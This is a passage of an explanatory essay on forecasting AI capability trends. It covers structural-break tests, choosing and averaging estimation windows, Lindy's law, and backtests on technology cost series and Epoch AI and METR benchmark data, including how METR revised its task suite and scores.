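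Boot and Pick turned this condition into a test. It checks whether a break is large enough for the newer data alone to forecast better, whereas an ordinary break test checks whether the change is zero. When the break date is known, the 5% threshold is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for an ordinary test. When the date is unknown, the forecaster may start the new window too early or too late, so the break has to be larger still. The break must be about 1.2 standard errors if it came 85% of the way through the data, and 3.0 if it came after the first 15%. The test's thresholds range from about 11 for late breaks to 24 for early ones, compared with 8.85 for Andrews's test.

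They applied both tests to 130 monthly US economic series, using ten-year windows and forecasting one month ahead. With a simple model that predicts each month from the previous one, Andrews's test found a break in 22% of the windows and theirs in 10%. With a model that used six earlier months, the figures were 11% and 4%. Dropping the old data only when the new test found a break gave a mean squared error 5.2% lower with the first model and 7.1% lower with the second than following Andrews's test. These averages cover only windows in which at least one test found a break. The reductions in RMSE are only about 3% and 4%, so the main benefit of the new test is to prevent unnecessary changes.

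The choice also doesn't have to be all or nothing. If the forecaster knows the size and date of the break, the best weight on the forecast from all the data is

weight = 1 / (1 + z²)

where z is the size of the break in standard errors, and the forecast from the newer data gets the rest. A break of one standard error gives each forecast half the weight, and a break of three leaves 10% for the full history. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate z. The search for a date picks out the largest apparent break, which tends to put too much weight on the newer data.

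### Which window to use

Pesaran and Timmermann showed mathematically that a forecaster should keep more data from before a break if the break was small, if few scores have arrived since, or if the scores became noisier at the break. All three conditions could apply to an AI trend shortly after a suspected acceleration.

They also tested practical methods on simulated data, in which the forecaster knew neither the date nor the size of the break. One method estimated the date and used only later data. Another, cross-validation, set aside the last quarter of the observations, tried every possible start date, and chose the one that had forecast those observations best. A third averaged the forecasts from all the start dates with equal weights. The table shows the change in mean squared error compared with using all 100 observations, with any break after the 75th:

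| What changed | Data after the estimated break | Window chosen by cross-validation | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2% | +3% | +3% |
| One coefficient, slightly | −14% | −17% | −21% |
| One coefficient, greatly | −60% | −44% | −44% |
| Only the noise, which quadrupled | +21% | +3% | +4% |

Using only the data after the estimated break was best when the break was large and easy to find, but risky otherwise. Averaging gave up part of that gain but reduced the losses in the other cases. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried using the estimated date and size of the break to calculate the ideal amount of pre-break data to keep. This usually did slightly worse than dropping all the pre-break data, because the estimates were too imprecise. Cross-validation would have a similar problem on an AI series of twelve scores, since testing on a quarter of them gives only three forecasts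 for choosing a window.

In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick calculated the expected squared error of forecasts when the mean of a series shifts by one standard deviation of the noise (σ), ten observations before the end of a sample of 100. The error is 1.82σ² for a forecast from all the data, 1.51σ² for an average of forecasts from windows of different lengths, and 1.10σ² for a forecaster who knows the break date and uses only the last ten observations. If there is no break, averaging raises the error only from 1.01σ² to 1.02σ². Averaging was more accurate than estimating the break date with Bai and Perron's method for shifts of up to 0.75σ, but less accurate for a shift of 1σ.

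The gains were smaller on real data. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock-market indices, in a sample that ended during the 2008 financial crisis. Averaging over windows gave an RMSE about 3% lower than using only data after the last estimated break, a significant difference in 40% to 45% of the series. But an expanding window, which keeps all past data, did almost as well, and averaging was not significantly better in any series, so most of the improvement came from keeping old data.

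A forecaster can easily fit a trend line to each of several windows of data and average the forecasts. For models A to F, lines fitted to the latest three, four, five and six models predict horizons of 24, 21, 21 and 15 hours at month 43. Their average on the log scale is 20 hours. Models D, E and F appear in all four windows and model A in only one, so old scores lose influence gradually, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether or when the trend broke. The forecast still depends heavily on F.

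Economists haven't found one method that works in every case. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 economic series, most of which contained breaks that mattered for forecasting. Modelling the breaks explicitly was important for accuracy in many cases, but simple rolling methods did well in many others. For a short AI series, averaging is a reasonable default because it loses little accuracy when there is no break. A forecaster with strong evidence of a large, lasting change should rely mainly on the newer scores.

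### What the age of a trend suggests

Break tests are used to detect past changes in a trend, but a forecaster also needs a rough estimate of how long the present trend will last. The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a starting point for this estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that growth must slow at some point, but disagrees with people who argue that AI progress will level off soon because every exponential trend eventually becomes an S-curve. He objects that this doesn't establish when growth will slow.

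For a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that the forecaster has no grounds to think that the present is an unusual moment in the trend's life. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between its start and its end, there is a 50% chance that the trend is still in its first half. More generally, for a trend that has lasted a years,

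P(the trend lasts at least r more years) = a / (a + r)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure he gives. He also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but seven years is the median under this formula. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long durations.

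The result depends on the date from which the forecaster measures the trend's age. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If the acceleration that Ho and colleagues place in April 2024 was real, the present trend was just over two and a half years old in December 2026, and the formula gives a more than 40% chance of another change within two years. It doesn't predict the direction of that change, which could be a slowdown or a further acceleration. Its central assumption, that the forecaster consults it at a random moment, is doubtful if a surprising score has just prompted them to do so.

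Alexander himself says that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, so knowledge of the causes can outweigh the trend's age. A forecaster can estimate when an epidemic will slow from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have worked out roughly where a given type of jet engine would reach its top speed, regardless of how long the speed record had been rising. For AI, forecasters have some information about planned data centres and the growth of computing power, but much less about how long researchers will keep finding new methods. Ho and colleagues say that slower growth in computing power would hold back their own trend, and that AI systems that contribute to AI research could speed it up. A forecaster with good evidence of either should change the forecast before there are enough scores for a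 break test to confirm the change.

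## Backtests on technology and AI capability series

AI progress resembles the falling cost of transistors or solar panels more than GDP or supermarket sales. Many technologies improve exponentially for decades, and their data series are often as short as those for AI.

### Growth rates of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting rule on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and dozens of industrial chemicals. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly figures. They went back to every possible year in each series, estimated the rate of improvement from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year. This gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years.

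They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never fade. If y is the log cost, the forecast made in year t for τ years later is

forecast = y(t) + τ · [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m

where m is the number of yearly changes in the window. This rule re-anchors the forecast every year and refits the slope on a rolling window. The slope depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because everything in between cancels out.

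If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the expected squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that arrive after the forecast, which no choice of window can prevent. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope. It grows with the square of the horizon, so short windows do the most damage to long-range forecasts:

| Horizon | RMSE, 5 changes in the window | RMSE, 16 changes | Extra error from the short window |
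|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.10K | 1.03K | 6% |
| 5 years | 3.16K | 2.56K | 23% |
| 10 years | 5.48K | 4.03K | 36% |
| 20 years | 10.00K | 6.71K | 49% |

The real errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to momentum, meaning that the shocks weren't independent and a year of unusually fast improvement tended to precede another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors at horizons from 1 to 20 years.

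Farmer and Lafond then lengthened the window from four changes to 16, and the forecast errors fell steadily. If rates of improvement had often shifted, the older data would at some point have made the forecasts worse. Some of the technologies had breaks in their trends, but they concluded that these breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. For technology costs, the best window was the longest one they could test on a reasonable number of series.

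Their measure exaggerates the benefit of long windows, however. They divided each error by the noise estimated from the same window, and five changes often give an estimate that is much too low, which makes the error look larger. According to their formula, moving from five changes to 16 reduces the measured squared error ten years ahead by a factor of 3.2, but only a factor of 1.8 comes from a better slope. They also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. Forecasters at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop, and those that remained were probably steadier than average.

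Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts starting from the latest cost were more accurate on average than extended regression lines, especially at short horizons. This supports re-anchoring forecasts to the latest observation, though probably less strongly for AI, because capability scores contain more measurement error than solar panel prices, and the error in one model's score doesn't carry over to the next.

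The increase in error from using a short window should carry over better to AI. The 13 frontier reasoning models in Epoch AI's data came out 53 days apart on average, so a one-year forecast extends about seven releases ahead. At that distance, the formula implies that a window of five changes gives an RMSE 23% larger than a window of twelve. Forecasters of AI progress should also expect large errors even from a correct trend, because the technologies that improved fastest were the noisiest. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year, and its yearly shocks were as large as that average fall.

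A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), used the same five-change window to test Wright's law, which predicts costs from a possible cause of progress, cumulative production, instead of from the date. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When a date-based forecast missed badly, the production-based one usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

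### Eight curves for four AI series

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough backtest of trend models on AI data. To test whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI compared how well different curves would have predicted later scores.

Epoch AI used four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding. It fitted eight curves to each:

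| Curve | Score at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant on each line, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with one bend, or none if the BIC prefers that | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
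| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

In the time-horizon series, which is already on a log scale, the exponential curve stands for growth much faster than exponential.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. It measured the errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, with six months as the main test. A longer horizon would have been a harder test of forecasting, but the data covered too short a period.

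It also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which models were counted. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either holding it flat between records or drawing a straight line from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

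On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split gave the best forecasts, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. In the reasoning split, reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI counted a curve as close to the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of trials that each left out a little of the data. Because more than one curve met this threshold, Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give very different forecasts three years ahead.

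On WeirdML, the single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change. The other three series draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so AI companies can train models by trial and error. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

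The study's biggest weakness is that Epoch AI chose the reasoning split after reasoning models had appeared. The split shows how much a forecaster could have gained by recognizing the change soon after it began, but not whether anyone would have done so. It also combines several changes that the data can't separate, because companies started to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning within a few months of one another.

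The evidence is also limited, because only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication, and only two for WeirdML. Five of the eight curves can hold their pace or speed up but can't slow down, so the comparison was better suited to finding an acceleration than a plateau.

Epoch AI refitted every curve at every step, so its results don't show how often to refit. They do support changing the form of the trend model when the technology behind the trend changes. For forecasts of the frontier, fitting reasoning models separately amounts to dropping all the older AI models and starting a new estimation window.

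Epoch AI later updated the comparison with ECI scores from 1 September 2026 and estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI used a bent line with no jump. Its slope rose from 8.2 points a year to 15.5 in early 2024, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Any jump in the data makes the later slope of such a line steeper, which may explain why this estimate is higher than 14. Over three years, the difference adds up to 4.5 points, or nearly one doubling of METR's time horizon by Epoch AI's original conversion.

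### Forecasting the ECI record of June 2026

The example below works through one real refitting decision using Epoch AI's published scores, as revised by September 2026. Its forecasts are new calculations, not forecasts published at the time.

By August 2025, six reasoning models had set records on the ECI:

| Model | Days after o1-mini | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 96 | 142.67 |
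| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 144.63 |
| o3 | 216 | 147.06 |
| o3-pro | 271 | 147.51 |
| GPT-5 | 329 | 150.00 |

The average date is day 185.3 and the average score 144.75. The least-squares slope is 0.03846 points a day, or 14.0 a year. Claude Fable 5 set a new record on day 635, in June 2026, and for that day the line gives

144.75 + 0.03846 × (635 − 185.3) = 162.0

Fable 5 scored 162.5, so a line fitted ten months earlier missed by only half a point.

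A forecaster who kept refitting would have done worse. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 and 2.3 points less than the line predicted. Including it lowers the slope to 12.7 points a year and the forecast for June 2026 to 160.1. Later refits recovered slowly:

| Latest model in the fit | Slope, points a year | Forecast from all reasoning records | Forecast from the latest six |
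|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.0 | 162.0 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October | 12.7 | 160.1 | 157.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | 12.6 | 160.1 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December | 13.1 | 160.7 | 159.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 13.1 | 160.7 | 160.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March | 13.4 | 161.1 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 14.0 | 161.8 | 163.9 |

The slopes in the table are from the expanding window. Six refits on that window all produced less accurate forecasts than the August line, even though the last refit came less than seven weeks before Fable 5. Swamy and Schinasi warned about this outcome. The rolling window's slope was more erratic. It fell to 10.2 points per year after GPT-5 Pro and reached 19.8 six and a half months later, after GPT-5.5 Pro.

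Records come often enough to make such swings a practical problem. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the ECI leader changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the typical leader held the lead for about seven weeks. Anyone who refits at each record will therefore publish a new forecast roughly every seven weeks.

The August line's success was partly luck. The scatter of the six scores around it implies a typical error of about 2.2 points for a forecast this far ahead, and a 90% prediction interval from 157.3 to 166.8. Every forecast in the table lies inside that interval, so one outcome can't show that the August line forecasts reliably better than the others.

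Small changes to the test also reverse the result. The line frozen after GPT-5 predicted the six records from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5 with an RMSE of 0.9 points, against 1.2 for a forecaster who refitted before each record on all earlier reasoning records. If the line had been frozen two months later, after GPT-5 Pro, its RMSE on the same six records would have been 1.9. It would then have included the unusually low score that made the refits less accurate, and that score would have kept its full weight, whereas its weight shrank with each refit.

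Data revisions can also change which forecast looks more accurate. Fitted to Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, the trend line up to GPT-5 gives 162.8 for June 2026, and the refit after GPT-5 Pro gives 160.7. The news site ProPakistani reported Fable 5's first score on the index as 161, about 1.5 points below the later figure. The refit missed that first score by 0.3 points and the older line missed it by 1.8, but the older line is closer to the later figure.

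The date of the comparison also matters. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August 2026, so the best score was still 162.5. On 27 August, the frozen line stood at 165.1 and the refit after GPT-5 Pro at 162.8. Some of the gap between these lines and the best score exists because a line through record scores keeps rising between records. The pause may also have been ending, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's separate index.

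The form of the trend model mattered more than refitting. One line through all eleven frontier models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rises 12.3 points a year and gives 158.5 for June 2026, which is 4.0 points too low, compared with 2.4 for the worst refit on all the reasoning records. A forecaster in August 2025 had six reasoning models as evidence for a separate line, so the choice was much easier than it would have been a year earlier.

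Ho and colleagues fitted a line to frontier models up to the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They picked a date just before the first reasoning models to make the test as hard as possible.

On Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which leaves out models from before 2023, the same exercise produces a much worse forecast. The five frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a slope of only 2.3 points a year, because GPT-4 scored so high for its release date. Extending that line to August 2025 gives 131.3. GPT-5 scored 150.0, so the forecast was almost 19 points too low.

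Refitting in December 2024, after o1, would have helped a great deal but not solved the problem. A line through all seven frontier models predicts 142.1 for GPT-5, 8 points too low, and a line through only the two reasoning models predicts 157.3, 7 points too high. The average of the two predictions is 149.7. It is this close to the actual score by coincidence, but it illustrates the case for averaging forecasts from different fitting windows soon after a suspected break.

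These two episodes suggest that keeping an outdated trend line is riskier than refitting too readily. Refitting after a disappointing model in late 2025 reduced accuracy by about two points. Keeping the line from before reasoning models would have reduced it by almost 19 points, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster pace.

### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

A forecaster can also re-specify a trend because growth seems about to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did this with METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

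time horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

The curve levels off at the ceiling γ. Growth in minutes is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half of γ. Ge and colleagues estimated that this point came on 6 June 2025 and argued that a plateau was therefore plausible.

The date implies a rough ceiling for the curve. METR measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and about 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that fits both must have passed through roughly two hours in early June, so its ceiling was about four hours.

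AI models were already above that ceiling when the paper came out. Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five days after the last model in the fit. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, the date on the paper. Todd puts its horizon at about 14 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, three and a half times the ceiling. He also estimates a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, which Anthropic released two months later, based on its results on other benchmarks. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in the meantime, but that explains little of the gap, since it raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 by only about 10%.

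METR's original trend would have done hardly better than the S-curve. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with the original doubling time of 207 days gives a time horizon of 4.2 hours at the release date of Opus 4.6. METR's later estimates of the doubling time also give forecasts that are too low. The estimate for the period since 2023, 131 days, gives 6 hours, and the estimate for the period since 2024, 89 days, gives 9.4 hours. Todd argues that a single model should barely change the best estimate of a trend, because it may be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. But two models in a row well above the S-curve's ceiling are enough to reject that curve, whatever the true growth rate.

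The S-curve fitted past data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve by minimizing errors in minutes, while METR minimized errors on a log scale. They also acknowledge that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

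Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so no plausible curve could miss it by much. The fit therefore depended mainly on a few models from 2025, whose horizons rose by similar numbers of minutes. An S-curve could match those horizons closely because its middle is almost straight.

Refitting wouldn't have made the S-curve a safe forecast. After Opus 4.6, a new fit would have had to raise the curve's ceiling from about four hours to roughly 14 or more. A surprising score also changes an exponential trend, but an exponential has no ceiling for a single release to exceed.

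Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying model's abilities and one for reasoning. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was forecast to reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Data from the first half of 2026 therefore couldn't distinguish the two forecasts, and both would have greatly underestimated Opus 4.6.

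The second model reveals a more serious problem with straight trend lines. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves, each starting after the last, can grow roughly exponentially for a long time and then stop when the final technology matures. A straight line would fit such data well until the slowdown. Their forecast of a plateau assumes that no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives, and they say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether one will. METR reported in its November 2026 update that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, which is evidence against a plateau that year. But the update used new and much longer tasks, so it can't show directly how far the old trend continued.

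## When the measurements change rather than the trend

A trend line can change even when no new AI model comes out, because the organisations that run the tests also add tasks, correct mistakes and re-run old models. A revision that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on the log scale but leaves the doubling time the same. The doubling time changes only if the time horizons of old and new models change by different factors, as happened twice in METR's data in early 2026.

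### METR's new task suite

On 29 January 2026, METR expanded the task suite behind its original trend from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy for a model to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had rated before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

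The doubling times changed as follows:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The new figure for the period since 2023 means 26% more doublings a year. The cause is visible in the scores of individual models. These six set records on both suites:

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
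|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The early scores fell and the later ones rose, so the line became steeper. Little of the change comes from METR fitting its old and new trends to slightly different sets of models. A line fitted to just these six models has a doubling time of 172 days with the old scores and 137 days with the new ones, almost the same proportional fall as between METR's two trends. Nearly three-quarters of the change in slope comes from the two versions of GPT-4, which were both more than two years old by then.

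The trend since 2019 hardly changed because GPT-4 came out near the middle of that longer series, where a lower score has little effect on the slope. The scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also stayed the same. When these three are added to the six models in the table, the same revisions shorten the doubling time by only 2 to 3%.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend. Chance also played a part. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and its new testing software, the models' horizons differed by 5% to 35%, with some higher on the new software and some lower. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the five.

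The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. METR considers the new suite better overall, which gives forecasters good reason to adopt its scores, but they shouldn't describe the drop from 165 to 131 days as an acceleration in AI progress.

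### The correction to Claude Opus 4.6

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even the corrected estimate is about three times the ceiling implied by the S-curve of Ge and colleagues.

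METR (2026) explained the mistake in a research note on 20 March. METR's software had penalized steep curves when it fitted each model's success rate against task length, so every curve came out slightly too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, the estimate tends to be too short. The mistake therefore made the trend look steeper than it was. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

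### Why the newest score is the least certain

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and its suite has few that Opus 4.6 usually fails. According to Planned Obsolescence, the suite has 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's Joel Becker said adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

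METR's March note tested how far other reasonable choices would have moved the corrected estimate of 12 hours:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available, about 15% of the suite, lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models changed by only 5 to 10%.
- Different curves for the link between task length and success gave estimates that varied by a factor of about 1.5.
- Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered it to 9 hours, although this makes the model's record strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them it falls to 50% sooner.
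- Allowing for errors in the task lengths lowered it by roughly 25 to 40% with METR's usual curve, though METR regards this figure as very uncertain.

The last adjustment matters for any suite with very long tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

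These choices mostly lower the newest horizons and leave older ones nearly unchanged, so they also flatten the trend. The newest score strongly affects the slope, so uncertainty in that score makes the slope uncertain too. Adding Opus 4.6 to the six models in the table above gives a doubling time of 132 days if its horizon is 12 hours, 141 days if it is 5.3 hours, and 116 days if it is 66 hours.

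Errors that affect all models alike change the slope much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift the predicted date of any milestone by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

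### Weighting scores by their precision

Ordinary least squares treats every score as equally reliable. Weighted least squares instead gives each squared error a weight, usually

weight = 1 / s²

where s is the standard error of the score. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. For most of the older models in the table it is about half a doubling.

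Suppose that in the invented series, models A to E each have a standard error of half a doubling, and F, the surprising newest model, has a standard error of a full doubling. F then gets a quarter of the weight that each of the other models gets.

| Weight on model F | Doubling time | Forecast for month 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 5.2 months | 15 hours |
| 0.4 | 5.5 months | 12 hours |
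| 0.25 | 5.7 months | 11 hours |
| None | 6.0 months | 8.5 hours |

Weighting also makes the forecast less sensitive to a later correction. If METR revised F's score by one doubling, the forecast for month 43 would move by 0.82 doublings with equal weights, but by 0.34 with a weight of 0.25.

A weight of 0.25 is probably too low, however, because even a perfectly measured model may lie above or below the trend. Some releases really are better than others. If τ is the standard deviation of this real variation, the weight should be 1/(s² + τ²). With τ at half a doubling, F's weight rises to 0.4 of the others' (second row of the table). A forecaster with only a dozen models can't estimate τ well, but assuming it is zero exaggerates the differences in reliability.

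METR's intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, as METR (2026) notes in a piece on the limits of time horizons. The interval for Opus 4.6 is also lopsided, extending 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above, which a single weight doesn't capture. The main drawback of giving little weight to models near the top of the task suite is that these will usually be the strongest models, so a forecaster will recognize a real acceleration later.

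### Why ECI scores of old models change

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no external unit such as human working time. Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the scale harder to interpret. The lack of an external unit also means that an old model's score can change without anyone retesting the model.

Suppose Epoch AI has estimated a benchmark's difficulty at 140 from a few early models. A new model, whose estimated capability is 150 based on other benchmarks, then scores only 50% on it, which suggests a difficulty closer to 150. Because Epoch AI estimates difficulty and capability jointly, its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty rises, and so do its capability estimates for older models that did well on the benchmark. Adding a new benchmark can have similar effects, because it gives information about every model with a score on it.

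The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so such a change can affect all the other scores. If new results widened the underlying gap between these two models by a tenth, Epoch AI would have to compress the scale to keep them 20 points apart. Claude Fable 5 would fall from 162.5 to 159.5 even if its underlying estimate stayed the same relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The slope for reasoning models would fall from 14 points a year to 12.7. The slope for other models would fall by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two slopes would stay the same.

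Holding the difficulties constant limits these changes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this to compare models from different half-years. It first fits one statistical model to all the results, which gives each question a difficulty, a slope and, for multiple-choice questions, a chance of guessing correctly. It then keeps these values fixed while estimating the capabilities of each half-year's models on the harder questions, so that all the estimates within a subject share a scale.

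A forecaster working in real time would have to set each benchmark's difficulty using only the results available so far, then hold it fixed. They would score each new model on the existing scale and estimate each new benchmark's difficulty from models that already had scores. This would keep the old scores unchanged, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the original difficulties, so the forecaster should periodically re-estimate everything and publish the result as a new version of the series.

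### Measuring models that have outgrown the tests

Fixed difficulties don't help once the best models solve nearly every task, which testers call saturation. METR's larger suite quickly approached this point, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. At that time, METR had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos was the last model on the old chart.

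*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether solved tasks still contain useful information. The researchers treated questions as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered them correctly. They gave an AI judge only transcripts of correct answers from two models and asked which model was more capable. They used these comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

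The judge's comparisons had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a simple baseline that assumed each new model was as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. Because that baseline allowed for no progress, an ordinary trend line would be harder to beat. The method was also unreliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten historical tests.

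For early 2025, the judge greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for non-reasoning models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge removed only about half of the error. A forecaster who relied on the judge's estimates could have missed the largest recent change in the trend, so such estimates can supplement harder tests but not replace them.

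METR chose harder tests for its November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

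The new tasks change the scale again, so a doubling time that includes them is not directly comparable with January's 131 days. Reliable task lengths are also expensive to measure. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and someone suitable would have to agree to do it. Longer suites will probably still depend on estimated task lengths, and their top scores will remain open to revision.

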